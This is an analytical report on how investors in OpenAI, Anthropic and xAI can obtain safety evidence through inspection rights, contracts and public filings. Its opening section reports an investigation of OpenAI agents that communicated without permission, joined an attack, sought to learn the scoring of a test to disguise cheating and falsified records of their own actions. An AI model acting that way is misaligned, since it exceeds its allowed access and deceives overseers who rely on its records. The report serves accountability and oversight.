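OpenAI gave its best-documented outside access to people with no investor rights. It asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 36 days after OpenAI admitted its role.

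Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The states' letter had repeated a common account of the motive, that the agents were trying to steal an answer key. Wijk's team concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could make cheating look legitimate. An investor reading press reports or financial statements in early August could not have discovered that.

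Even the full transcripts would have been hard for an investor to use. Agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The team relied heavily on AI models to read the material. A reader of the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, noted that this reading used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's expense, by the team's own estimate. An investor using the standard inspection clause would have to pay for such an analysis itself.

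METR's access also had limits that an investor might not accept. The investigation focused on July 7 to 13 and left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. Several LessWrong readers argued that this control meant the report was not fully independent. The objection is reasonable, since METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. But Wijk and colleagues described the limits openly and stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their account of the agents' behavior therefore seems fairly reliable.

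OpenAI published a 37-page report the same day. It covered a longer period, and in it OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents. Together, the two reports gave the public more information about the agents than a large investor would probably have received by then under the standard contract.

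The reports contain much less about the people in charge. METR's assignment did not cover how OpenAI investigated the incident. OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, but it did not say in its summary why the team that noticed the problem in May failed to alert the right people, or whether anyone had objected to running the tests with reduced safeguards.

An investor that still has section 220 rights could use them to try to fill part of that gap. OpenAI's admission about missed warnings would help the investor show a credible basis for investigating the board's oversight, so a demand sent after August 26 would be stronger than one sent in July. The investor could ask for minutes showing when the company's directors learned of the May observation and what they did about it. But if only the Safety and Security Committee discussed the warnings, the minutes may belong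 to the foundation, and the investor would have to argue that the company holds a copy.

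## Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing made its investor contracts much easier to study than OpenAI's. On October 7, 2026, the LessWrong user loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's investors' rights agreement, voting agreement and Long-Term Benefit Trust agreement were all private. Nineteen days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, listed an investors' rights agreement, the charter, the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the exhibits.

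### The investors' rights agreement

Anyone can now compare Anthropic's agreement with NVCA's form. For safety evidence, these points matter most:

- how many shares make an investor a Major Investor, and whether the contract names anyone who qualifies regardless
- whether the scheduled documents go beyond accounts, share counts and the budget
- whether the company can refuse to show anything confidential, as in the form, or only a narrower class of secrets
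- how the contract defines a competitor
- whether any right to information survives a listing

The filed text presumably shows the terms just before the listing, and early investors may have signed different ones. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes no side letters, though some investors may have had them.

The value of the stake an investor needed depends on the share price. In its last private round, in May 2026, Anthropic sold shares at $589.01 each and was valued at $965 billion, according to Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*. Those figures imply about 1.64 billion shares. The table applies that price to the three thresholds Palantir used at different times. These are not Anthropic's thresholds, but they show how much a threshold can be worth at a company this valuable.

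| Threshold | Value at $589.01 a share | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 shares | $295 million | 0.03% |
| 5 million shares | $2.9 billion | 0.3% |
| 10 million shares | $5.9 billion | 0.6% |

An early investor could have met any of these thresholds for far less money, because the contract sets them by the number of shares held rather than the amount paid.

Anyone repeating this calculation with the filed agreement would need to check whether its share threshold predates a stock split. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the stock opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares. New stock can explain only a small part of the increase in the share count, so Anthropic seems to have split its stock about ten for one. If so, the May price equals about $59 per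 new share, and a threshold of 5 million new shares would be worth $295 million at that price.

Six firms, including Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, co-led the May round (GIC, 2026). GIC's announcement quoted Anthropic as expecting the money to advance its safety and interpretability research and pay for computing power and products. Under NVCA terms, investors could not have used the budget to check how much went to safety. As a foreign investor, GIC may also have accepted limits on its access to technical information to avoid a national security review.

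Investors may have received nothing on schedule for the last five months before the listing. On June 1, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. If Anthropic's contract followed the form, and the company concluded that SEC rules required it to pause reporting, it could have withheld the second-quarter accounts due on August 14 and the third-quarter accounts due on November 14. A fund with billions of dollars invested would then have first read the results for the first half of the year in the public prospectus. The fund could still have asked to inspect records during those months.

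### What the investors' director could see

Until the listing, outside investors holding voting preferred stock elected one of Anthropic's seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. According to loops, common stockholders elected chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, and the trust had filled three of its four seats.

Razavi had the same statutory right to inspect records as any other director, and under its safety policy Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to the whole board. Under the reasoning in the FairX case, she could probably have discussed a report with her colleagues at Spark unless an agreement prevented it. The other preferred stockholders had a weaker claim to hear from her because, although they helped elect her, she did not work for them.

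The trust's majority did not take away any of these rights, but it limited what one investor's director could achieve. Directors elected by the trust could outvote her if she wanted the board to commission a fuller report, and they could set up a safety committee without her. They could also have improved her access, because if they asked management for a full account of an incident, it would normally have gone to every director.

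Investors could not get information through the directors chosen by the trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company, so the directors they choose have no fund to report to. The trustees' expertise varies. Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of one trustee, Ben Bernanke, an economist who once led the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If so, its directors may be good at noticing a missing report but less likely to question the tests on which reports are based.

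Razavi's seat once came with a partial veto. Earlier versions of the charter required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions, which were listed in a private agreement. The last charter before the listing dropped that rule but kept a weaker one, under which some new stock issues, such as for a new employee plan, could trigger compensation for existing investors if their director had not approved them. That would have given management a reason to keep her satisfied, although it was not directly connected to safety. In loops' view, the investors' rights agreement probably gave her further powers.

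The listing took control of that seat away from the preferred stockholders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that stockholders generally now elect three of the seven directors, and that an LLC owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of that vote through a single special share. Ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which Anthropic offered only Class A to the public. A fund that bought a tenth of all Class A shares would have just under 5% of the vote and could not elect anyone without the founders' votes.

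According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive a class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters, and they lose it if they join a rival.

### What Amazon and Google held

Zinner, citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this class the same economic rights as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. The shares generally convert to Class A, which carries a vote, when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

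Amazon and Google had much the same formal position while Anthropic was private. Amazon's annual reports described its holding as non-voting preferred stock and notes convertible into that stock, and Amazon said in 2024 that it would not have a board seat. In March 2025, The New York Times reported from court filings that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and had no voting rights, board seats or board observers.

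The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google in 2024. It closed the Amazon inquiry in September because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the merger rules to apply, so that decision provides little evidence about Amazon's rights. In November it found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. A modest stake and a voice on the board can sometimes be enough for material influence, so the finding is good evidence that Google did not have strong governance rights at the time. It is weaker evidence about Google's access to information, since a company can receive a great deal of information without having any influence.

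Under the NVCA form, Anthropic could probably have refused to give Google and Amazon its reports and records, because both companies train models that compete with Claude. Any special access they had must then have come from other contracts. Those contracts could not have worked unless the companies received some information about the business. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, and some of Amazon's depends on computing capacity, so each company has to learn whether Anthropic has met the conditions. Anthropic redacted the targets in the public versions of the contracts.

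None of this is safety evidence, but the technical work in the partnerships comes closer to it. Anthropic trains models on chips that Amazon designs, and engineers from both companies work together on the software that runs them. Amazon's engineers may learn a lot about how Claude uses a chip without learning how it behaved in safety tests. Amazon and Google also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. They can test the released model themselves, and they may hear of some misuse before Anthropic does.

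Unlike an ordinary investor, a cloud provider also has its own records of a lab's activity on its servers. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment on Amazon's servers, Amazon might have a log of the unusual traffic, although cloud contracts usually restrict how a provider can use information about its customers.

Amazon also had the bargaining power to ask for more information. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow, at a valuation of $350 billion. Other investors had offered to buy at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon got a price less than half of what others had offered, so it could presumably have negotiated briefings on test results too.

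Since the listing, Amazon and Google have also been able to use section 220, unless another contract prevents it. The statute requires a person to own stock, but the stock doesn't have to carry voting rights. Directors must disclose material facts when they ask stockholders to vote, but this duty benefits non-voting holders much less because the company rarely needs to ask for their vote.

### The public benefit statement

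One document owed to Anthropic's stockholders has to deal with something other than money: the statement that a public benefit corporation must send them at least every two years. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Under section 366 of Delaware's corporate law, the statement must contain:

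1. the objectives the board has set for promoting the benefit and the interests of the people the company affects
2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
3. objective factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company is meeting the objectives
4. an assessment of its success

The third item could include safety evidence, but only if the board chooses standards that call for it. If the directors decided to measure the share of major models that outside experts tested before release, the statement would have to give that share, even if it was low. If they decided to count serious incidents, it would have to give the count. But the directors could instead measure published research papers or staff hours spent advising governments, and the statement could then meet every requirement without mentioning any tests.

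Even demanding standards would produce totals, not the records behind them. Model testing results fit this format best because they are already numbers. An incident log might become a yearly count with a short description of the worst case. Internal disagreements hardly fit, although a board could report how many formal safety complaints staff made and how many the company upheld.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021, so it should have sent at least two of these statements. Section 366 does not require a company to publish them or use an outside standard. A charter or bylaws can require both, as well as an outside check or a yearly statement. Anthropic's charter and bylaws are now public. Someone who bought shares in November 2026 could use section 220 to ask for a statement from the previous three years. The buyer would still need a proper purpose, such as investigating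 a credible sign that the directors had neglected the public benefit.

The listing made it far easier to sue directors for neglecting their balancing duty. The 2% stake that section 367 requires at a private company would have been worth $19.3 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. At a listed company, plaintiffs together need 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Zinner gave a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, so about 22,500 shares would have been enough.

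Such a case would still be hard to win. The directors meet the duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that read a worrying Risk Report and released the model anyway could probably pass that test by recording its reasons, but a board that never asked for the report would have more trouble showing its decision was informed.

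The 2% limit applies to lawsuits over the balancing duty. Section 367 does not mention the duty to send a statement, so a stockholder with a single share could argue that they can sue for an overdue statement. A successful suit would force the company to produce the statement, but not to choose better standards.

### What the prospectus disclosed about safety

A prospectus is a better source than most investor contracts in one respect, because buyers who lose money can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. An investor in a private round usually has to prove intent to deceive, or at least recklessness, to win a federal securities fraud case.

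That liability encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, often in general terms. Mowshowitz, who read the October version closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary business problem. He thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot", along with its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz writes often about AI risk and expects more candor about it than a securities lawyer would recommend. But his criticism matters to investors because Anthropic's public warnings elsewhere are much stronger.

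The prospectus was more informative about strategy. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A private investor would have had to look for this strategy in the business plan attached to the budget. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic would accept evaluators who work inside the company, but would not slow its development unless the whole industry did. Given these points, an investor could ask what testing the company does before it lets a model work on its successor.

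Anthropic then amended the prospectus, adding its third-quarter accounts and new language on AI safety. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covered the amended version on November 3. SEC staff normally review a prospectus and send the company questions, which can prompt changes like this. The SEC usually publishes those letters and the company's answers, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, or about mid-December 2026 in this case. The letters may show whether Anthropic added the safety language on its own initiative or because a regulator asked for it.

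### Before and after November 19

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The table compares a Major Investor's position before that date, assuming NVCA terms, with every stockholder's position now.

| | Major Investor before the listing | Any stockholder now |
|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | Within 180 days, with an audit if negotiated | Public and audited, with the first set due by March 31, 2027 |
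| Quarterly accounts | Within 45 days | Public, on a similar schedule |
| Budget and business plan | Yes | No |
| Inspecting records and questioning officers | Yes, but the company could refuse to show confidential records | No contractual right |
| Section 220 | Waived | Available |
| Written account of major risks | Not on a schedule | In the annual report, with updates each quarter |
| Suing over the public benefit duty | 2% of the shares | 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less |

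Anthropic's former Major Investors have mainly lost private conversations with its officers, in which they could ask whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and might get an honest answer. An SEC rule, Regulation FD, now bars Anthropic from giving material information to selected investors unless it also tells the public or the recipients agree to keep it confidential. A fund that agrees will usually have to stop trading the stock until the information is public, which many funds would not accept. Amazon and Google can still receive sensitive information under the confidentiality terms of their commercial contracts.

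Stockholders have gained some information that no private investor gets on a schedule. For example, officers must report trades in the company's shares within two business days. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that Anthropic's finance chief exercised stock options on November 27 to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each, and sold the same number that day for about $75 million. Executives sell for many ordinary reasons, so a sale alone is not evidence of a safety problem, but investors could see if an officer had sold shortly before a bad test result came out.

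If Anthropic were the lab in the earlier example of the January 2027 break-in, the change would require it to file a public notice within four business days of deciding that it had suffered a material cybersecurity incident. That rule concerns harm to a company's own systems and data, so an agent that attacked someone else's computers might not trigger it. The next fixed deadline would be the annual report at the end of March. Anthropic could not safely describe an escaped agent in the report's risk section as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over filings that allegedly treated a security problem as hypothetical after the company had discovered it.

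A public stockholder could therefore read a description of a serious incident by March 31, while a private investor on NVCA terms might wait until June 29 for a note in the annual accounts. If the engineers had stopped the agent before it got out, neither investor would probably hear of it.

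## xAI

Delaware's section 220 probably never covered xAI's investors, because Elon Musk set the company up in Nevada. Nevada lets stockholders see less of a company's records than Delaware does. Since a merger in 2026, xAI's investors have owned stock in SpaceX, a Texas corporation. Texas law may let them see more, except for emails and messages.

### From Nevada to Texas

xAI went through five changes that affected what its investors could see:

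- On March 9, 2023, Musk's company X.AI Corp. came into existence in Nevada, according to the state business portal's record, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023).
- xAI took the status of a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to a public benefit corporation, and dropped it in May 2024.
- On March 28, 2025, it acquired X, the social network.
- On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired the combined business, X.AI Holdings Corp. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives both merger dates.
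- On June 12, 2026, SpaceX shares were due to start trading on Nasdaq and its Texas exchange, after an offering at $135 a share (SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026)).

Benefit corporation status would have given xAI's investors one extra document. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required xAI to get an outside assessment of its social and environmental impact each year and to publish a report. Delaware requires neither an outside assessment nor publication. A report on "public impact" could have omitted every failed test, and xAI kept the status only about long enough for one report to come due.

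xAI did not announce the change. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* described it the following year, from records at Nevada's secretary of state. An investor who had checked the register in the meantime would have known before the press did.

### Nevada's two inspection rights

Nevada splits inspection into a right that many stockholders have and a right that almost none do. Nevada Legislature (2026) publishes both sections.

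Under NRS 78.105, a stockholder can inspect the articles of incorporation, the bylaws and the stock ledger, which lists the registered holders and their shares. None of these records would contain safety evidence. To inspect them, the stockholder must have been on the register for at least six months, hold 5% of the shares, or have written authority from holders of 5%.

NRS 78.257 lets stockholders with at least 15% of all the shares inspect the "books of account and financial statements" and pay for an audit of them. In a company worth $200 billion, that stake would be worth $30 billion. Smaller holders can combine their shares to reach 15%, and could use the ledger to find one another.

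Even a 15% holder may have no right under the section, which does not apply to a company that sends its stockholders a detailed annual financial statement or has filed all its required SEC reports for the past 12 months. xAI could therefore have ended the right by sending out such a statement. If it sent the statement only to its largest investors, as the NVCA form requires, a smaller holder could argue that it had not sent it to "its stockholders".

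The procedure also discourages requests. The board can demand a confidentiality agreement, a power added by a 2023 amendment, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *Nevada Enacts Changes To Stockholder Inspection Statute* (2023). A stockholder who sues and loses pays the company's legal fees, and one who uses the information for a purpose unrelated to the investment commits a gross misdemeanor.

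Under Nevada law, a company cannot limit this right in its articles or bylaws. The statutory section does not mention separate contracts, so an investors' rights agreement might still remove it. An investor worried about safety would lose little if it did, because the right does not cover board minutes or test files.

### Texas and the 2025 limit on messages

Texas law, as written, gives stockholders broader inspection rights. Under section 21.218 of the Business Organizations Code, a stockholder with a proper purpose can examine the company's books, accounts, minutes, share transfer records and "other records". The stockholder must have held shares for at least the six months before the demand, or own 5% of the company. The records must be reasonably related to the purpose and "appropriate" to examine for it.

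The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* narrowed this right on May 14, 2025, the effective date given in Counsel Stack's *Examination of Records* (2026). Records no longer include emails, text messages, similar electronic communications or information from social media accounts, unless the particular message "effectuates an action by the corporation". An email in which directors approve a release would probably count as a record, but an engineer's email objecting to the release would not, because it changes nothing by itself.

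The scope of "other records" is less clear. SpaceX could argue that the phrase means formal documents like the ones listed before it. An investor could answer that the legislature would not have needed to exclude emails if "other records" were that narrow. The investor's reading seems better, and it would cover a written test report or a dated incident log. SpaceX could still argue that a file of prompts that defeat its safeguards is not "appropriate" for a stockholder to copy.

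Under a further rule in the 2025 act, a stockholder's purpose for inspecting a listed company's records is not proper if the company reasonably determines that the demand is connected with an active or pending lawsuit in which the stockholder is, or is expected to be, its opponent. The rule also covers suits that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. Stockholders often inspect records to decide whether to sue, so SpaceX could try to use the rule to refuse stockholders who are considering a suit. They can still seek records through the lawsuit itself, and the act preserves a court's power to order an inspection.

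| | Nevada | Texas | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Six months or 5% for the ledger, articles and bylaws; 15% for the accounts | Six months or 5% | Any stockholder on the date of the demand |
| Records covered | Those records only | Accounts, minutes and "other records", but few messages | Nine kinds of formal document, with narrow exceptions |
| Model testing results | No | Arguably | Mainly if they went to the board for a decision |
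| Incident logs | No | Arguably | Mainly if they went to the board for a decision |
| Internal safety disagreements | No | Arguably for a memo, almost never for an email or chat | Mainly if they appear in minutes or papers for a board decision |

The merger complicates stockholders' access to xAI's test files and logs. These presumably belong to xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary, and the Texas subsection gives access to "the corporation's" records. SpaceX could therefore tell a stockholder that it does not hold the logs. Delaware's statute expressly addresses subsidiaries' records, but the Texas subsection does not mention them.

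### What the merger did to investors' contracts

If an xAI investor's contract included the NVCA form's optional clause on company sales, the investor would have lost its information rights in two steps. The merger with SpaceX on February 2 would have ended its right to inspect records and question officers. Because SpaceX was still private, the investor might have kept receiving financial statements for about four months, until SpaceX listed.

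The inspection right would probably have been lost even without the clause. An investor that exchanged all its xAI stock for SpaceX stock has no xAI shares to count toward the threshold, so it would need a new agreement with SpaceX.

The time for xAI investors to ask for information rights was before the merger closed. Preferred stockholders with a separate veto over a sale could have made better reporting a condition of their consent. Those without a veto had little leverage because both mergers were, by SpaceX's description, deals between companies under common control.

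An investor would need Musk's agreement to replace its lost rights with a board seat. His Class B shares let him elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, and he can choose the rest as long as he holds most of the combined vote.

### Lenders

Lenders can have better rights to early warning than stockholders. A typical loan agreement requires the borrower to send regular accounts and to promptly report any default, major lawsuit or other event that could seriously harm its ability to repay. The borrower would have to report a safety failure that serious when it happened, not with the next quarterly figures. The lender would normally get a description of the legal or financial problem, but not the underlying test results.

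xAI owed enough for such clauses to matter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described it two days after the merger as "saddled with billions of dollars in debt" and under growing regulatory scrutiny. At the end of March, the combined company owed $29.1 billion, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of its prospectus.

SpaceX's warning about that debt mentions restrictive covenants, which limit what a borrower may do, and the lenders' power to demand early repayment after a breach. It does not describe any reporting duties, so it does not show whether a lender had a right to be told about a safety failure at xAI.

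Some of the lenders' rights were also short-lived. In June 2026, SpaceX announced that it would sell bonds to repay its temporary bridge loan in full (SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026)). It priced $25 billion of the bonds the next day (SpaceX 2026). Any right to reports under the bridge loan would normally end with repayment. Bondholders in a listed company mostly depend on its public filings.

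### The Grok images

Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million. Satter, Wang and Dastin of Reuters described images of women, and sometimes minors, in revealing underwear or edited into degrading poses. In January, xAI announced new measures to block such requests. Authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere opened investigations.

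Investors could learn about this failure as quickly as anyone else, because the images were public. They could not see whether xAI had tested for it before release, when the first complaints arrived, or whether any staff had objected. The log of complaints would have been especially useful, because Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. It could have shown investors whether staff had records of any.

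The law at the time would not have entitled investors to this information. xAI was still private, and if its holding company was a Nevada corporation like the original X.AI Corp., a long-standing stockholder could have demanded the articles, the bylaws and a list of other stockholders. Holders of 15% of the stock might have obtained the accounts, but these would have shown legal costs at most.

An investor on NVCA terms could have asked for the pre-release tests and the complaints log, but xAI could have refused both requests on grounds of confidentiality. The better option was to ask an officer whether anyone had tested the image tool on photographs of real people. The investor would have learned more from a plain "no" than from the accounts. It had only about a month to ask before the merger made even its right to talk to officers uncertain.

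A SpaceX stockholder who has held shares for six months or owns 5% of the company could make a stronger demand today. People who received their shares in the February merger reached six months in August, but those who bought in the June offering have to wait until mid-December unless they own 5%. A demand could say that the stockholder wants to investigate whether managers ignored warnings about the image tool, and ask for the test reports, the incident log and any written review.

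SpaceX would probably resist on all the grounds above, arguing that the records belong to a subsidiary, that they are not appropriate to copy, and that the stockholder is preparing to sue. The stockholder seems most likely to obtain a finished test report, and almost certainly could not obtain staff chats about the tool. Even with the records, a claim might fail, because the 2025 act protects directors and officers of listed companies unless a breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

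### What SpaceX disclosed

SpaceX's move toward a listing revealed more about the episode than those inspection rights could have. On April 24, seven weeks before trading began, The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) carried a Reuters report that SpaceX had warned in its filing that it could lose access to some markets. The company cited as an example an inquiry that Ireland's data protection regulator had opened in February. According to The Jerusalem Post, which ran the same story, it was unclear whether regulators might shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI.

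The prospectus also linked the risk to Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which apply fewer safety filters, according to the news report *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December, partly because of complaints about sexualized images.

That figure became public before NVCA terms would have guaranteed an xAI investor access to it. If xAI's financial year ended in December, those terms would not have required its 2025 accounts until June 29, 2026, after both the merger and the listing.

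But investors can learn little about Grok from the reserve alone. SpaceX restated its accounts to include xAI and X, so the total presumably covers older disputes at the social network too. The amount was $354 million by SpaceX's first quarterly report on August 4, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). The company might have paid settlements or lowered its estimates, and the totals alone don't show which. *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists privacy and patent cases in the same report, alongside those over the images.

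In its prospectus, SpaceX warns that it "may not be able to identify or resolve" every AI failure in advance, despite the resources it devotes to testing. It also acknowledges that people have already misused its AI and that it could "continue" to face claims and investigations, which is more honest than presenting the danger as hypothetical. The warning is general and omits what xAI tested before releasing the image tool, how many complaints it received and what its staff advised.

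SpaceX was still giving its AI business the management team, controls and procedures that a company of its size needs, and admits that "many of these steps are not yet complete". An investor concerned about oversight could ask which of the missing controls apply to releasing a model.

SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing did not mention the exodus of xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SOC sent its letter on June 16, four days after the shares began trading. The prospectus's warning about the AI business lists "leadership turnover" among things that may happen during a period of rapid change, but it names no one. The co-founders may have left for reasons unrelated to safety, but an investor who knew their names could have asked them why.

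## Writing a clause that covers safety evidence

An investor has the most leverage just before it pays. NVCA's *Series A Preferred Stock Purchase Agreement* (2020) notes that the parties usually sign on the day the sale closes, so either side can back out until then. A lab that is still waiting for the money has a good reason to answer questions, but once it has been paid, it owes the investor only what the contract and the law require.

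An investor can keep some leverage after closing by paying in stages. Foley explains that the October 2025 purchase agreement added optional terms for this, with each later payment depending on a milestone. An investor could pay half at closing and the rest once an outside evaluator has tested the lab's next major model and investors have received the report. The milestone should be delivery of the report, not a good result, because a lab that needs a good result to get paid has a reason to choose easy tests. Foley warns that staged deals lead to more disputes and recommends objective milestones, which is another reason to tie payment to delivery of the report rather than to a finding that the model is safe.

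Existing investors get another chance to negotiate a safety clause when the lab raises more money. Major Investors have a right to buy into new rounds, but according to NVCA, the parties often waive it and negotiate who gets the shares. An investor could offer its waiver in exchange for the clause. This works only if the company needs that investor's vote, since a majority of the Major Investors can waive the right for everyone.

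### Questions before the purchase

An investor should put its questions in writing. In the 2020 purchase agreement, the company states that it has made available all the information the buyers requested to decide whether to invest, though the parties can limit this to information "reasonably available" to the company. A lab that ignored a written question about incidents could therefore be making a false statement when it signs. If the lab refuses to answer, its lawyers will probably ask to exclude that question from the statement, and the investor will at least know what the lab declined to share.

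The best questions ask for facts the lab probably has on file:

- What is the highest danger rating that any of your models has received, including models you have not released?
- When has an AI system reached the internet or an outside computer without permission since January 1, 2025?
- How many employees objected in writing to a model's testing or release in the past year, and what did managers decide?
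- Which of these matters went to the board?

A lab may worry that a fund will ask these questions, decline to invest and share the answers with a rival. The fund can sign a confidentiality agreement first, and the lab can save the most sensitive answers until the two sides agree on a price.

### Statements of fact and their exceptions

In the purchase agreement, the company makes statements of fact, called representations, and lists any exceptions to them in a disclosure schedule. According to NVCA, the representations are mainly meant to get the company to disclose information, and preparing the schedule drives the investigation on both sides. Nixon Peabody calls these schedules a key tool in deals that may move too fast for extensive research.

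The AI wording in the current US form has little to do with safety evidence. According to Orrick's *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026), a law firm's guide, the wording covers a company's use of generative AI tools, including whether the company complies with licenses and laws and whether using the tools has weakened its rights to its own intellectual property. The UK model form covers all AI, and has the company state that its AI systems do not pose a risk or cause harm and that it has governance policies and documentation. No leading lab could honestly make the first statement without a long list of exceptions, which an investor would want to read.

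The law firm Torys (2025) reported that AI-specific representations were increasingly common and that investors may seek ones on internal AI governance. Reed Smith, another law firm, advises companies to document how they evaluate and monitor their models. If a lab states in the contract that it keeps these records, the investor knows they exist and can ask for them later.

The 2020 purchase agreement has three terms that an investor could adapt to cover each kind of safety evidence.

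| Existing representation | Version for an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Drug trials: the results given to buyers are accurate and complete, and the company knows of no others that cast reasonable doubt on them | The same statement about model testing results |
| Data breaches: the company knows of no unauthorized access to its confidential information | The company knows of no case in which its AI systems reached an outside computer without permission |
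| Corruption: the company is not the subject of any allegation or investigation | No employee has formally complained that the company broke its own safety framework |

An entry in the disclosure schedule might read: "On November 12, 2026, a test agent accessed an outside website for 40 minutes before staff cut the connection." The lab may fear that such entries will become public if it later files the purchase agreement with the SEC. NVCA notes that some lawyers deliver the schedule separately from the agreement to avoid this.

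The lab will also want to limit the statements to what it knows. The form counts only the knowledge of officers named in the contract, but the parties can include what those officers would have learned from a reasonable investigation. An investor should ask for that option and for the head of model testing to be among the named officers. For example, if OpenAI had sold shares in June 2026, after missing the May warning, and stated that its officers knew of no agent with forbidden internet access, the statement might have been true under the narrow definition but false under the broader one.

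An investor may be able to recover money for a false representation without proving that the lab meant to deceive. But it will usually have no claim over a problem that the lab listed as an exception in the schedule. If the schedule lists an escaped agent, the investor should therefore ask, before signing, for a lower price or a promise to fix the problem.

Some labs may be unable to make these statements, for example because they have no central incident log. For young companies without anti-corruption controls, the 2020 form suggests having the company promise to set them up after the closing. A lab could similarly promise to start an incident log within 90 days.

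### Promises that investors already accept

Representations describe the company at closing. To learn about later events, an investor needs a covenant, which is a promise about what the company will do. NVCA's investors' rights agreement has three optional covenants that could serve as templates.

The anti-corruption covenant is the best model for reporting. The company must promptly notify investors of any "Enforcement Action", which the 2020 purchase agreement defines to include even an allegation. It must also answer investors' requests for information about its compliance or certify that it is complying. Unlike the inspection clause, the covenant has no exception for confidential information. Investors have therefore already persuaded companies to report one kind of embarrassing problem before a court rules on it.

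The cybersecurity covenant is a better model for the safety work itself. Within 180 days, the company must make commercially reasonable efforts to assess risks to its data and systems, put safeguards in place and train staff. It does not have to send investors the risk assessment, so an investor that copied this covenant for AI safety would have the lab's promise to do an assessment but no right to read it.

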